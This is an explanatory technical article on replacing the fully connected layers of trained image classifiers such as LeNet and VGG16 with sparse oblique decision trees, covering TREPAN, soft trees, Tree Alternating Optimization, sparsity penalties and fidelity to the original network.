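# Replacing part of a trained neural network with a decision tree, and judging whether the two are equivalent

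## Neural networks, decision trees and the swap between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A decision tree is also a function, but a person can follow it because it reaches its answer through a short series of tests. Since a network works in stages, an engineer can cut a trained one in two, keep the first part and replace the second with a decision tree. The engineer trains the tree on the numbers that the second part received, paired with the answers that part gave. If the tree then gives the same answers as the second part on all or nearly all of the available data, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, call the tree "approximately functionally equivalent" to the part it replaces.

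### A network as two functions

A network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers x, the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through a sequence of layers made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The fixed function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(s) = max(0, s). For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 turns the inputs 3 and 2 into the sum 3, so its activation is 3. The inputs 1 and 4 give the sum −3, so the activation is 0.

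The usual small example is LeNet, a network from Bell Labs for reading handwritten digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a cheque reader built on networks of this type that was processing several million cheques a day. LeNet's early layers are convolutional, meaning that each neuron receives only a small patch of the image and the same weights are applied to every patch, so the layer produces a map of where some pattern occurs. The last layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives every activation of the layer before.

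Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, give the sizes for their version. An image of 28 × 28 pixels goes through 20 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, which produce 20 maps of 24 × 24. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves each side to 12. A second round with 50 filters and another pooling step leaves 50 maps of 4 × 4, or 800 numbers. These go into a fully connected layer of 500 neurons and then a layer of 10 neurons, one per digit. The digit with the largest output is the network's answer.

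Write F for everything up to the 800 numbers and M for the fully connected layers after them. Then the whole network is

f(x) = M(F(x)).

The vector z = F(x) is the feature vector. Replacing the module M with a tree T gives the hybrid T(F(x)). Training does not mark a boundary between F and M. Hada and colleagues call their division operational, and say that some later architectures blur the distinction between extracting features and classifying them. In LeNet, however, the change from convolutional to fully connected layers is a natural place to divide the network.

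Judging any of these models takes two sets of examples. Training data are used to set the weights of a network or the tests of a tree. Held-out data are not used to fit the model or to choose among candidate models. A model's error rate is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the true label. The rate on held-out data matters more, since a model can do well on its training data by memorising them. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The LeNet that Hada and colleagues trained has a test error of 0.61%, or 61 of the 10,000 test images.

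### Hard and soft, straight and oblique

A decision tree starts at a root node, which holds a test with two outcomes. Each outcome leads either to another node with its own test or to a leaf, which carries a label. Suppose a network had only two features, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 4, and a module that outputs "9" when z₁ is at least as large as z₂ and "4" otherwise. One tree for this module has the test z₁ ≥ 2 at the root. Inputs that pass it are tested on z₂ ≥ 3, and the rest on z₂ ≥ 1. In both cases, passing the second test leads to the leaf "4" and failing it leads to "9". The input (3, 2) passes at the root, fails at z₂ ≥ 3 and ends at "9", which matches the module's output. The input (3.5, 3.2) passes both tests and ends at "4", although the module outputs "9".

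That tree is axis-aligned, meaning that each node compares a single feature with a threshold. On a plot of z₁ against z₂, each test is a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree can only approximate the module's diagonal boundary with a staircase. The three tests above give the wrong answer on an eighth of the square. Cutting the square into 25 vertical strips instead of two, with one threshold on z₂ in each, reduces the error to a hundredth of the square but takes 49 tests.

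An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features at each node, w·z + b ≥ 0, where w is a list of weights and b is a bias. One node with the test z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 reproduces the toy module exactly. With 800 features, however, a single test could involve 800 weights, too many for a person to interpret. Sparse oblique trees therefore keep most weights at zero, and their training algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), penalises nonzero weights.

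The difference is large on real features too. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained a slightly different LeNet on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. This LeNet had 400 features and 59,134 parameters in the module. The best axis-aligned tree from CART, the classic tree-building algorithm, had 5,567 nodes and a test error of 23.4%. A sparse oblique tree with 12 leaves had an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point above the network's.

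All these trees are hard, meaning that an input follows exactly one path. In a soft tree, the input follows every path, and each path has a weight. A node sends the input to the right with probability σ(w·z + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and to the left with the remaining probability. For the input (3, 2), the oblique test above gives a sum of 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the right leaf assigns "9" a probability of 0.9 and the left leaf 0.2, the tree's output for "9" is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.71. In a deeper tree, the weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. A small change in w makes a small change in the output, so the gradient methods that train networks also work on soft trees. But every node contributes to every output, which is why Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán regard the soft tree as a black box too.

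### Thirty years of imitating whole networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on turning a trained network into something readable. The earliest method dates from 1988, many more followed in the 1990s, and the field has recently revived after a decline.

Part of the early work treated the problem as a search. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe the standard procedure. It assumes that every neuron is either fully on or fully off, and it searches each neuron's incoming links for sets whose combined weight is enough to switch the neuron on, regardless of what the other links carry. Each such set becomes a rule. A neuron with inputs B, C and D, each of weight 2, and a threshold of 3 yields the rules "B and C", "B and D" and "C and D". Towell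 and Shavlik improved on this procedure by grouping links of similar weight and writing one rule in place of several, here "at least 2 of B, C and D". A full search is impractical for neurons with many links, because twenty links already have about a million subsets, and each neuron in the first fully connected layer of the LeNet above has 800 links. Practical versions cut the search short and produced rules that only approximated the network.

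The other approach treats extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. Craven and Shavlik (1994) proposed it in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. The network labels examples, and a learning algorithm fits rules or a tree to those labels. The literature of the time called this "pedagogical", a name that *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces to a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. It is now usually called teacher-student training.

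*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, the best-known early algorithm for extracting a decision tree from a trained neural network. An ordinary tree-building algorithm has fewer examples to work with at deeper nodes, because each split divides them. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and having the network label them. For each node, it draws random feature values that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node, and it uses at least 1,000 examples to choose the split. It always expands the node with the largest expected gain in fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and network give the same answer. The splits have the form "at least m of these n conditions", and the experiments limited each tree to 15 decision nodes.

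Craven and Shavlik tried it on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds axis-aligned trees directly from the data. All figures are for test examples.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
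| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees did better than trees built from the data alone on every problem, so learning from the network helped. On some problems, though, the tree did not match the network closely. On the promoter data, the tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagreed on about one example in seven. The networks were also tiny, with one hidden layer of at most 40 neurons.

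Two decades later, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a convolutional network as the teacher for a soft tree of depth 8 that worked directly on the pixels of MNIST. Trained on the true labels, the tree reached an accuracy of 94.45%. Trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities, it reached 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. On a data set of printed letters, using a teacher closed less of the gap, raising the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0% when the teacher, a group of networks, had 95.9%.

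Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves of a soft tree was slightly more accurate than using only the leaf with the highest path probability. But explaining an averaged answer from a depth-8 tree involves all 255 decision nodes, so they reported only the most probable leaf, whose answer can be explained by eight tests. Another way to simplify a soft tree is to turn each soft test into a hard one after training. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say that this loses considerable accuracy and does worse than training a hard tree from the start. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) still uses this approach, training a soft tree with a penalty that favours simple structure, then converting it into a hard oblique tree and pruning the small weights.

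### Why replace only a part

A tree that imitates a whole image classifier has to start from pixels, and a single pixel carries little information about what an image shows. Hada and colleagues compare two sparse oblique trees for MNIST, both trained with TAO. The tree on raw pixels has 75 nodes and a test error of 5.69%, while the tree on LeNet's 800 features has 27 nodes and an error of 1.67%. Since the training algorithm is the same, the improvement must come almost entirely from the features, which the network learned in order to tell the digits apart. The smaller tree still has nearly three times LeNet's error of 0.61%, but it comes much closer to LeNet than the trees that start from pixels, including Frosst and Hinton's.

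Hada and colleagues attribute the limits of the older work to its use of axis-aligned trees and small problems, on which a tree trained directly on the data performed nearly as well as the network. This holds for three of the four problems in the TREPAN results, but on heart disease such a tree trailed the network by more than 13 points.

A theoretical argument also supports this. Learning a decision tree only by querying the network as a black box is computationally hard in general. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time by also using the network's internal activations. The algorithm assumes that the activations encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly, which has to be tested for each network. Converting the whole network exactly is not an easy alternative, because it produces a very large number of nodes, as *Efficiently Transforming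 Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) points out.

Some earlier rule-extraction methods also work on parts of a network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe methods such as CRED and DeepRED, which fit a separate decision tree to each neuron and then merge the results into rules about the original inputs. Merging is the difficult step, and DeepRED's running time grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Replacing a module requires no merging, because F stays unchanged and the tree's tests refer to z. More recent work also fits trees to inner layers without replacing anything. The method in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, uses neuron activations to derive rules that indicate whether an image contains a given feature.

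### What the swap is for

The main reason to replace a module of a network with a tree is to explain what the module does. A sparse tree shows which features each decision uses. In the Fashion MNIST tree of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, for example, the node that separates sneakers from bags uses 32 of the 400 features. If the tree copies the module closely enough, the module may depend on the same few neurons, but showing this takes separate evidence.

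A tree can also be faster than the module it replaces. An image of a sneaker passes through four nodes in that tree, which have 445 nonzero weights in total, while the module would use all 59,134 of its parameters. But F still has to run. In the LeNet of Hada and colleagues, going by the layer sizes, the fully connected layers hold about 94% of the parameters but do only about 18% of the multiplications, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times. Replacing them with a tree would therefore shrink the stored model far more than it would reduce computation. Frosst and Hinton have stronger grounds for saying that their tree will "often be much faster", because it replaces the entire network.

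Finally, the hybrid can replace the original network, so that a person can check the last steps of each decision. Its own error rate then matters more than whether the tree works the way the old module did, because the module is gone and disagreeing with it does no harm where it was wrong. However, only the steps from z onward are readable. A user can see that the tree sent an image left because certain neurons were active, but not what those neurons respond to in the image, which Hada and colleagues call an open problem.

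## Training the tree on the module's inputs and outputs

To build the hybrid T(F(x)), an engineer needs a trained network, a set of images and an algorithm that fits decision trees to labelled examples. Hada and colleagues set out the procedure, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán follow it with one change to the labels:

1. Choose where to cut the network. Both papers cut after the last convolutional layer. In VGG16, a larger convolutional network that Hada and colleagues adapted to photographs in 16 classes, this gives 8,192 features.
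2. Freeze the network, so that no weight in F or M changes from here on and a given image always produces the same features and the same answer.
3. Run every training image xₙ through F and store the feature vector zₙ.
4. Run every zₙ through M and store the answer, yₙ = M(zₙ).
5. Fit several trees of different sizes to the pairs (zₙ, yₙ).
6. Choose one of them by its results on validation data, which are examples set aside for this choice. The test images have to stay out of it.
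7. Put the tree in M's place and compare the hybrid with the original network on the test images.

After step 4, the fitting algorithm doesn't use the images. For MNIST, it works on a table of 60,000 rows, each with 800 activations and one answer. It doesn't use M's weights either, so M can have any number of layers.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the same method with whole neural controllers as the teachers, training one tree per agent. It trains each tree on 100,000 situation-action pairs, with each situation described by 50 features, and measures the tree's fidelity on another 20,000 pairs.

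### Class labels or probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities. The probability of class k is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all classes j. So M(z) can mean either the full list of probabilities or only the most probable class, and the engineer must choose which one the tree should copy.

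Probabilities carry more information than class labels, which can be "9" for two images even when the module gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.51. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) builds trees from a teacher's probabilities for this reason. It also warns that overfitting makes the probabilities a teacher assigns to its own training examples rather poor, and it replaces them with averages over several rounds of cross-validation. This averaging doesn't work for copying a module, because each round trains a new teacher, which would have its own features.

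*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) explains that when the targets are probabilities, fitting a tree with CART becomes a regression with one output per class instead of a classification problem, and the class with the largest output is the tree's answer. Each leaf typically stores the average of the probability vectors for the training examples that reach it.

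Fitting the tree to probabilities can make its answers agree less often with the module's. Suppose three training images end up in the same leaf, and the module, which distinguishes only "4" from "9", gives "9" the probabilities 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05. A leaf fitted to class labels answers "9", which matches the module on two of the three images. A leaf fitted to probabilities answers "4", because the average probability of "9" is about 0.36, and it matches the module on only one. A small hard tree also copies the probabilities crudely, since a tree with 12 leaves can output only 12 different vectors. If equivalence means giving the same answers, class labels are the more direct target, and both Hada and colleagues and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán put a single class label in each leaf. Frosst and Hinton did gain from using probabilities, but their trees were soft, and the gain was in accuracy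 on the true labels rather than agreement with the network.

### True labels or the module's answers

Hada and colleagues trained their trees on the true labels instead of M(z). They say in a footnote that this is equivalent to using the network's predictions, because their networks have almost no training error. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán define the targets as the module's outputs and reserve the true labels for when the aim is the most accurate hybrid. They too expect the choice to make little difference in practice.

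The footnote is right about VGG16's training set, where the network's error is 0.2%, or about 32 of 16,000 images, so the two columns of labels differ in about 32 rows. But on the test images its error is 6.79%, or about 217 of 3,200. To agree with the network on those 217 images, the tree has to give the same wrong answers, and the true labels don't indicate what those answers are. A tree trained on true labels may still repeat many of the mistakes, since it uses the same features and is likely to confuse the same classes, such as a husky and a white wolf. Whether it does has to be measured, because a low training error doesn't show it.

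Switching to the network's answers on the same images would barely help here, because that adds only the 32 training mistakes and still leaves out most of what the network does when it is wrong. Having the network label images it did not train on would help, because 10,000 such images would include almost 700 mistakes at the test error rate.

The choice matters more for the Fashion MNIST network of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán. Their best tree has a training error of 5.4%, and they give the network's error as about one percentage point lower. The network therefore misclassifies roughly 2,600 of the 60,000 training images, and for each of these the module's label differs from the true one. If the network classifies a certain kind of shirt as a coat, a tree trained on the module's labels learns to do the same, while training on the true labels penalises it for doing so.

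A similar problem arises when choosing among the finished trees. Hada and colleagues look for the sparsest tree whose validation accuracy is close to the highest. But a tree gains accuracy whenever it corrects one of the network's mistakes, and each correction is a disagreement with the network. For a tree meant to imitate the module, the share of validation images on which the two agree seems the better criterion.

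### Growing a tree greedily

Any algorithm that trains trees on labelled data can fit the module's input-output pairs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that exact solvers, which search for the best possible tree, could use the teacher's outputs in place of true labels. However, the computation an exact search needs can grow exponentially. *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018) reports that one well-known exact solver is practical only for trees of depth 2 to 4.

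CART avoids the search by growing the tree one node at a time. At each node it chooses the test that splits the examples into the purest two groups, where a pure group is one dominated by a single class. The usual measure is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. A group of 50 fours and 50 nines has an impurity of 0.5. A test that divides it into one group of 40 fours and 10 nines and another of 10 fours and 40 nines lowers the impurity to 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32 in each. For axis-aligned tests, CART can try every feature with every threshold that separates two neighbouring values, up to 48 million tests at the root of a tree on LeNet's 800 features. It keeps the best test and repeats the process in each group. Once the tree is grown, CART usually prunes it.

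CART never revises a test it has chosen, even if a different one would have worked better with the tests that came later. Suppose four equal clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, with "4" at two opposite corners and "9" at the other two. Cutting the square down the middle leaves both halves evenly mixed, so the impurity doesn't fall, although one more test in each half would classify every point correctly. Marton (2026) argues more generally in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that choosing the best test locally at each node often leads to a suboptimal tree.

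CART has even more trouble with oblique tests, because it can't enumerate all weighted sums of 800 features. The standard approach adjusts one weight at a time, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali report that it tends to get stuck, so an axis-aligned tree often performs better than an oblique one of similar size.

### Tree Alternating Optimization

TAO starts with a complete tree and improves it. The starting tree can come from CART or have random weights. For VGG16, Hada and colleagues started from a tree of depth 6 with 127 nodes and random weights, and ran 40 passes over it. TAO tries to minimise

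E(Θ) = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(zₙ; Θ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁.

Here Θ is the set of all weights, biases and leaf labels in the tree. In the simplest version, the loss L is 0 when the tree's output matches the target and 1 when it doesn't, so the first sum counts the mismatches. The second sum runs over the decision nodes, and ‖wᵢ‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values of the weights at node i. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty on the weights.

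Minimising E over all nodes at once is intractable in general, but two facts let TAO work on one node at a time.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call the first fact the separability condition. Each example follows a single path through the tree, so two nodes i and j at the same depth never receive the same example. If all other nodes stay fixed, changing one affects only the loss on the examples that reach it, and E splits into a term for node i, a term for node j and a constant. The same holds for any two nodes if neither is below the other. TAO can therefore update all the nodes at one depth independently and in parallel.

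The other fact is that the best update for a single node is the solution to a much simpler "reduced problem". For a leaf, the solution is the most common target among the examples that reach it. For a decision node, TAO holds both subtrees fixed and runs each example that reaches the node through each of them. If exactly one subtree gives the correct answer, the example gets that side, "left" or "right", as its pseudolabel. If both are correct or both are wrong, the test at this node can't affect whether the tree gets the example right, so TAO leaves the example out. TAO then looks for the w and b that send as many of the remaining examples as possible to their labeled side, where an example goes right if w·z + b ≥ 0 and left otherwise. Each example sent to the wrong side is one mismatch for the whole tree.

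Take the two-feature module from the introduction, which outputs "9" when z₁ ≥ z₂, and its axis-aligned tree with the root test z₁ ≥ 2. Inputs that pass go right. The right subtree answers "4" if z₂ ≥ 3 and the left one if z₂ ≥ 1; otherwise both answer "9". Suppose six training points reach the root:

| Point | (z₁, z₂) | Module | Left subtree | Right subtree | Pseudolabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
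| A | (3, 2) | 9 | 4 | 9 | right |
| B | (1.5, 1.2) | 9 | 4 | 9 | right |
| C | (2.4, 2.8) | 4 | 4 | 9 | left |
| D | (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 9 | left |
| E | (3.5, 3.2) | 9 | 4 | 4 | none |
| F | (3, 0.5) | 9 | 9 | 9 | none |

The current root test sends B left and C right, so the tree gets both wrong, and it gets E wrong whichever way the root sends it, for three mismatches out of six. No test on a single feature puts A, B, C and D all on the correct side, but the test z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 does, since the four differences are 1, 0.3, −0.4 and −1. With this test at the root, only E is still wrong.

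The change at the root also changes which points reach the nodes below. The right subtree now receives A, B, E and F, all with the target "9", and the left subtree receives C and D, both with the target "4". Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call such subtrees pure, and TAO replaces each with a single leaf. The resulting tree has one test and two leaves, and it is correct on all six points, including E. It happens to be identical to the module, but other lines also separate the two groups of points, and TAO could have found one of those instead.

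Finding the best oblique test for the reduced problem is still intractable in general, so TAO replaces the count of mistakes with a smoother loss, usually the logistic loss. Standard software can quickly minimise this loss plus the L1 penalty. An example whose weighted sum is s = w·z + b contributes ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the loss if it should go right and ln(1 + eˢ) if it should go left.

The L1 penalty pushes some weights to exactly zero. For the four points with pseudolabels above, a λ of 0.8 or more makes both weights zero. With λ slightly below 0.8, only z₂ has a nonzero weight, so the test can't separate A from D, which have the same z₂. When λ is small enough, the test uses both features and classifies all four points correctly. A node whose weights are all zero sends every example to the same side, so TAO can remove it along with the subtree that no longer receives any. TAO does this only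 at the end, because an empty subtree can receive examples again in a later pass.

TAO passes through the tree from the deepest nodes up to the root, and repeats this until E hardly changes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali also tried going from the root down, as in the example, and found little difference. Each pass takes at most as much computation as fitting one logistic regression per level of the tree, each on the whole data set.

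If TAO accepts only updates that improve the reduced problem, E can never rise, although Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say that this check is often unnecessary in practice. TAO stops at a local optimum, where no update to one group of nodes lowers E while the others stay fixed, with no guarantee of how close the result is to the best tree. It still improves considerably on CART. On the raw pixels of MNIST, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali started from an oblique CART tree with 410 decision nodes and a test error of 11.03%, and TAO reduced it to 230 decision nodes and an error of 5.66%.

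### Controlling how sparse the tree is

An engineer chooses λ by fitting a series of trees with increasing values of λ. Larger values give smaller trees with fewer nonzero weights. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali start each fit from the previous tree. Hada and colleagues picked the VGG16 tree for λ = 1 over the slightly more accurate one for λ = 0.01 because it uses 1,366 features instead of 4,423.

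Using a single λ for the whole tree leaves nodes near the root with far more nonzero weights than nodes near the leaves. The loss at a node is a sum over the examples that reach it. At the root there are 60,000 examples, while a node further down may have only 6,000, so the same λ is about ten times as strong relative to the loss at the lower node. The root's test is therefore among the hardest to read, even though it is part of the explanation for every input.

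Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán correct for this with an exponent α. They multiply the penalty at node i by the number of training examples that reach the node, |Rᵢ|, raised to the power α:

λ |Rᵢ|^α ‖wᵢ‖₁.

Dividing by |Rᵢ| gives the penalty's strength per example, λ |Rᵢ|^(α−1). Ordinary TAO has α = 0, which tends to make nodes near the root dense. With α = 1, the strength per example is the same at every node, and with α > 1 it is greater at nodes with larger |Rᵢ|. The algorithm doesn't change, because |Rᵢ| stays constant while TAO updates node i.

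Two of their Fashion MNIST trees show the effect. In the tree with λ = 0.001 and α = 1, the L1 norm at the root is multiplied by 0.001 × 60,000 = 60, and the root uses 122 of the 400 features. In the tree with λ = 100 and α = −0.25, the factor is about 6.4, and the root uses 341 features. The first tree also has fewer nonzero weights overall (1,298 against 1,701) and a lower test error.

Raising α too far makes the tree collapse. At α = 0.5, this happens with λ = 100, where the factor at the root is about 24,500 and the root loses all its weights. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 24.5 and the tree still performs well. A fairly wide range of combinations of λ and α gives similar test errors, so the engineer can choose the sparsest of the resulting trees.

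### More inputs for the teacher to label

A frozen network can label any number of new inputs without the human effort that true labels require. TREPAN generated extra inputs so that its deeper nodes had enough examples. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) does this more systematically for axis-aligned trees.

The algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions, to the training inputs. Within each component, the features vary independently. The tests on the path to a node confine each feature to an interval, and together these intervals define a box. To draw a new input for the node, the algorithm picks a component, favouring those with much of their probability inside the box, and then draws each feature from that component's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval. Every input drawn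 this way reaches the node. The older "born-again" method draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node, so for a node at depth 10 in a balanced tree it would keep only about one draw in a thousand.

The teacher then labels the new inputs, and the algorithm chooses the test with the largest drop in Gini impurity, as CART does. It used 1,000 new inputs per node to imitate a random forest (a large collection of trees) that predicts diabetes risk, and 200 to imitate a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

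Bastani and colleagues compared the fidelity of trees grown with active sampling to that of CART trees on held-out data. They mostly used the F₁ score, which combines the share of a class that the tree identifies with the share of cases it assigns to that class correctly, taking the teacher's answers as the truth. With neural networks as teachers, active sampling raised the score from 0.949 to 0.956 on breast cancer data, from 0.964 to 0.997 on skin diseases and from 0.820 to 0.842 on prostate cancer. The largest gain in a classification task, from 0.818 to 0.900, came with a random forest as the teacher on the prostate data, which has 97 samples. Active sampling beat CART on all twelve problems, but the data sets were small, and extra examples should help most when data is scarce.

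The trees were also more stable. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model with 2,000 draws, any two had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes on average, against 22% for the born-again method. With 20,000 draws, the figures were 67% and 25%. If two runs give very different trees for the same teacher, it is hard to treat either as the explanation of how the teacher works. Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of draws grows, their tree converges to the one the greedy algorithm would build with unlimited data. That tree can still differ from the teacher and from the best tree of its size.

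This method has two problems when applied to a module inside a network. First, an oblique test involves several features at once, so a node's region is no longer a box, and drawing one feature at a time doesn't work. Second, many feature vectors can never occur. LeNet's features come out of ReLUs, so none of them is negative, and they depend on one another in ways that a mixture of independent bell curves would miss. Training on impossible vectors would make the tree use up its few tests on inputs that F never produces.

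It is probably better to run new images through F, so that every z is one the module could actually receive. For whole networks, Frosst and Hinton suggest using unlabelled data or synthetic images from a generative model, and both would work here too. Unlike the training set, real unlabelled images also provide examples of the network's mistakes at their normal rate.

### Why F cannot be trained along with the tree

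Networks learn by gradient descent. For every weight, the training procedure calculates how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly, and then it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight v in F, the calculation has to pass through whatever comes after F. With a tree T in that place, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂T · ∂T/∂z · ∂z/∂v.

For a hard tree, the middle factor is zero almost everywhere. In the toy example, the input (3, 2) passes the test z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0, so the tree outputs "9". Changing z₁ to 3.01 or 2.99 leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and provides no information about how to improve F.

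Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore leave F unchanged, and they note that this is no limitation if the goal is to understand the original network's features. Joint training would defeat that goal, because a changed F would produce features that the original module never received. Joint training makes sense only when the hybrid is meant to be a good classifier in its own right.

A soft tree does have a gradient. In the soft version of the toy test from the introduction, the output for "9" at (3, 2) has a slope of about 0.14 with respect to z₁, and backpropagation can pass this slope back into F.

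Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues (2020), in *The Tree Ensemble Layer*, built a network layer on this principle. It adds up the outputs of several soft trees and trains together with the layers before it. Hazimeh and colleagues replace σ, which never reaches exactly 0 or 1, with a "smooth-step" function. It is 0 below −γ/2, 1 above γ/2, and in between follows the curve

S(t) = −2t³/γ³ + 3t/(2γ) + 1/2.

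Inputs far from a node's boundary thus take a single branch, as in a hard tree, and those near the boundary take both. In one experiment with a tree of 1,024 leaves and γ no larger than 1, the average input soon reached only about one leaf. But an input's gradient comes only from nodes where it takes both branches, so the original problem returns when γ is very small.

On Fashion MNIST, a convolutional network with a layer of soft trees reached 92.97% accuracy, compared with 92.99% for one with ordinary fully connected layers, and had about an eighth of the parameters. But the two networks were trained separately, and the tree layer did not imitate a module, so the result doesn't show how an existing network works. A sum of several soft trees is also much harder to read than one hard tree.

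Other methods keep the tree hard and change how they calculate the gradient. Marton uses a straight-through estimator. The tree makes hard decisions when it computes an answer, but the gradient calculation treats the hard step as if it had a slope. This lets a hard axis-aligned tree be part of a larger model trained by gradient descent. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, object that the procedure optimises a slightly different function from the one it evaluates, and that the errors can build up during training.

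Their alternative is to write a hard oblique tree as a small ReLU network that gives every leaf a score. Let sᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ be the weighted sum at node i. A leaf's score is the sum of |sᵢ| over all the nodes, minus |sᵢ| for each node on the leaf's path where the input takes the other branch. Nothing is subtracted for the leaf the input reaches, so that leaf always has the highest score, and picking it gives exactly the hard tree's answer. The scores also change gradually with the weights and with z. For the input (3, 2) in the toy tree, the right leaf scores 1 and the left leaf 0, and moving z₁ to 3.01 raises the right leaf's score to 1.01. In principle, a gradient could also pass through these scores into F, but Panda and colleagues' classification experiments train trees directly on tabular data and on MNIST images.

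The method can also fit a tree to a frozen module's outputs, so it is an alternative to TAO. Panda and colleagues report higher accuracy than TAO on every classification data set they compared, and lower error on four of five regression data sets. They asked for TAO's code, but it wasn't available when they submitted the paper, so they took their TAO figures from earlier publications.

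## Which modules a small tree can imitate

The main evidence on how well a sparse oblique tree can replace a module comes from three image classifiers. Hada and colleagues used VGG16 and a LeNet for handwritten digits, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used another LeNet for pictures of clothing. In each case, a tree with at most 39 nodes replaced the fully connected layers at the end of the network and came within about one percentage point of the original network's test error. These cases are favourable because the early layers do most of the processing needed to classify an image. No small tree can imitate certain other modules, and this is easy to prove for some of them.

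### Three image classifiers

VGG16 is the largest of the three. Hada and colleagues took 16 classes, ranging from goldfish to warplanes, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each class had 1,000 training images, 100 validation images and 200 test images, all of 64 × 64 pixels. They took a trained VGG16 and trained it further on these classes. Its convolutional layers end in 512 maps of 4 × 4, which gives the 8,192 features. The module has two layers of 4,096 neurons each and an output layer of 16, with about 50 million parameters in total.

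The tree they chose to imitate this module has 19 tests and 20 leaves, and it uses 1,366 of the features. It misclassifies 7.90% of the test images, compared with 6.79% for the network. Starting TAO from five different random trees gave very similar results.

They also fitted a tree with 16 leaves, the fewest that can produce all 16 answers. It uses only 408 features and has an error of 9.56%. The tree groups the classes mostly by their usual surroundings. Land animals share one branch, and container ships and speedboats share another with killer whales and coral reefs. Goldfish are on their own, probably because the training images show them in bowls.

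| Network and data | Module parameters | Tree nodes | Network test error | Tree test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 16 ImageNet classes | 50.4 million | 39 | 6.79% | 7.90% |
| VGG16, one leaf per class | 50.4 million | 31 | 6.79% | 9.56% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 405,510 | 27 | 0.61% | 1.67% |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | 59,134 | 23 | about 10.7% | 11.7% |

(The parameter counts for VGG16 and the MNIST network follow from their layer sizes.)

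Except for the one-leaf-per-class tree, the gap is about one percentage point each time. On MNIST, that is large compared with the network's own error. Even a more accurate tree of the same size, with an error of 1.46%, is wrong more than twice as often as the network. Where the error rates are close, the tree and the network may still misclassify different images.

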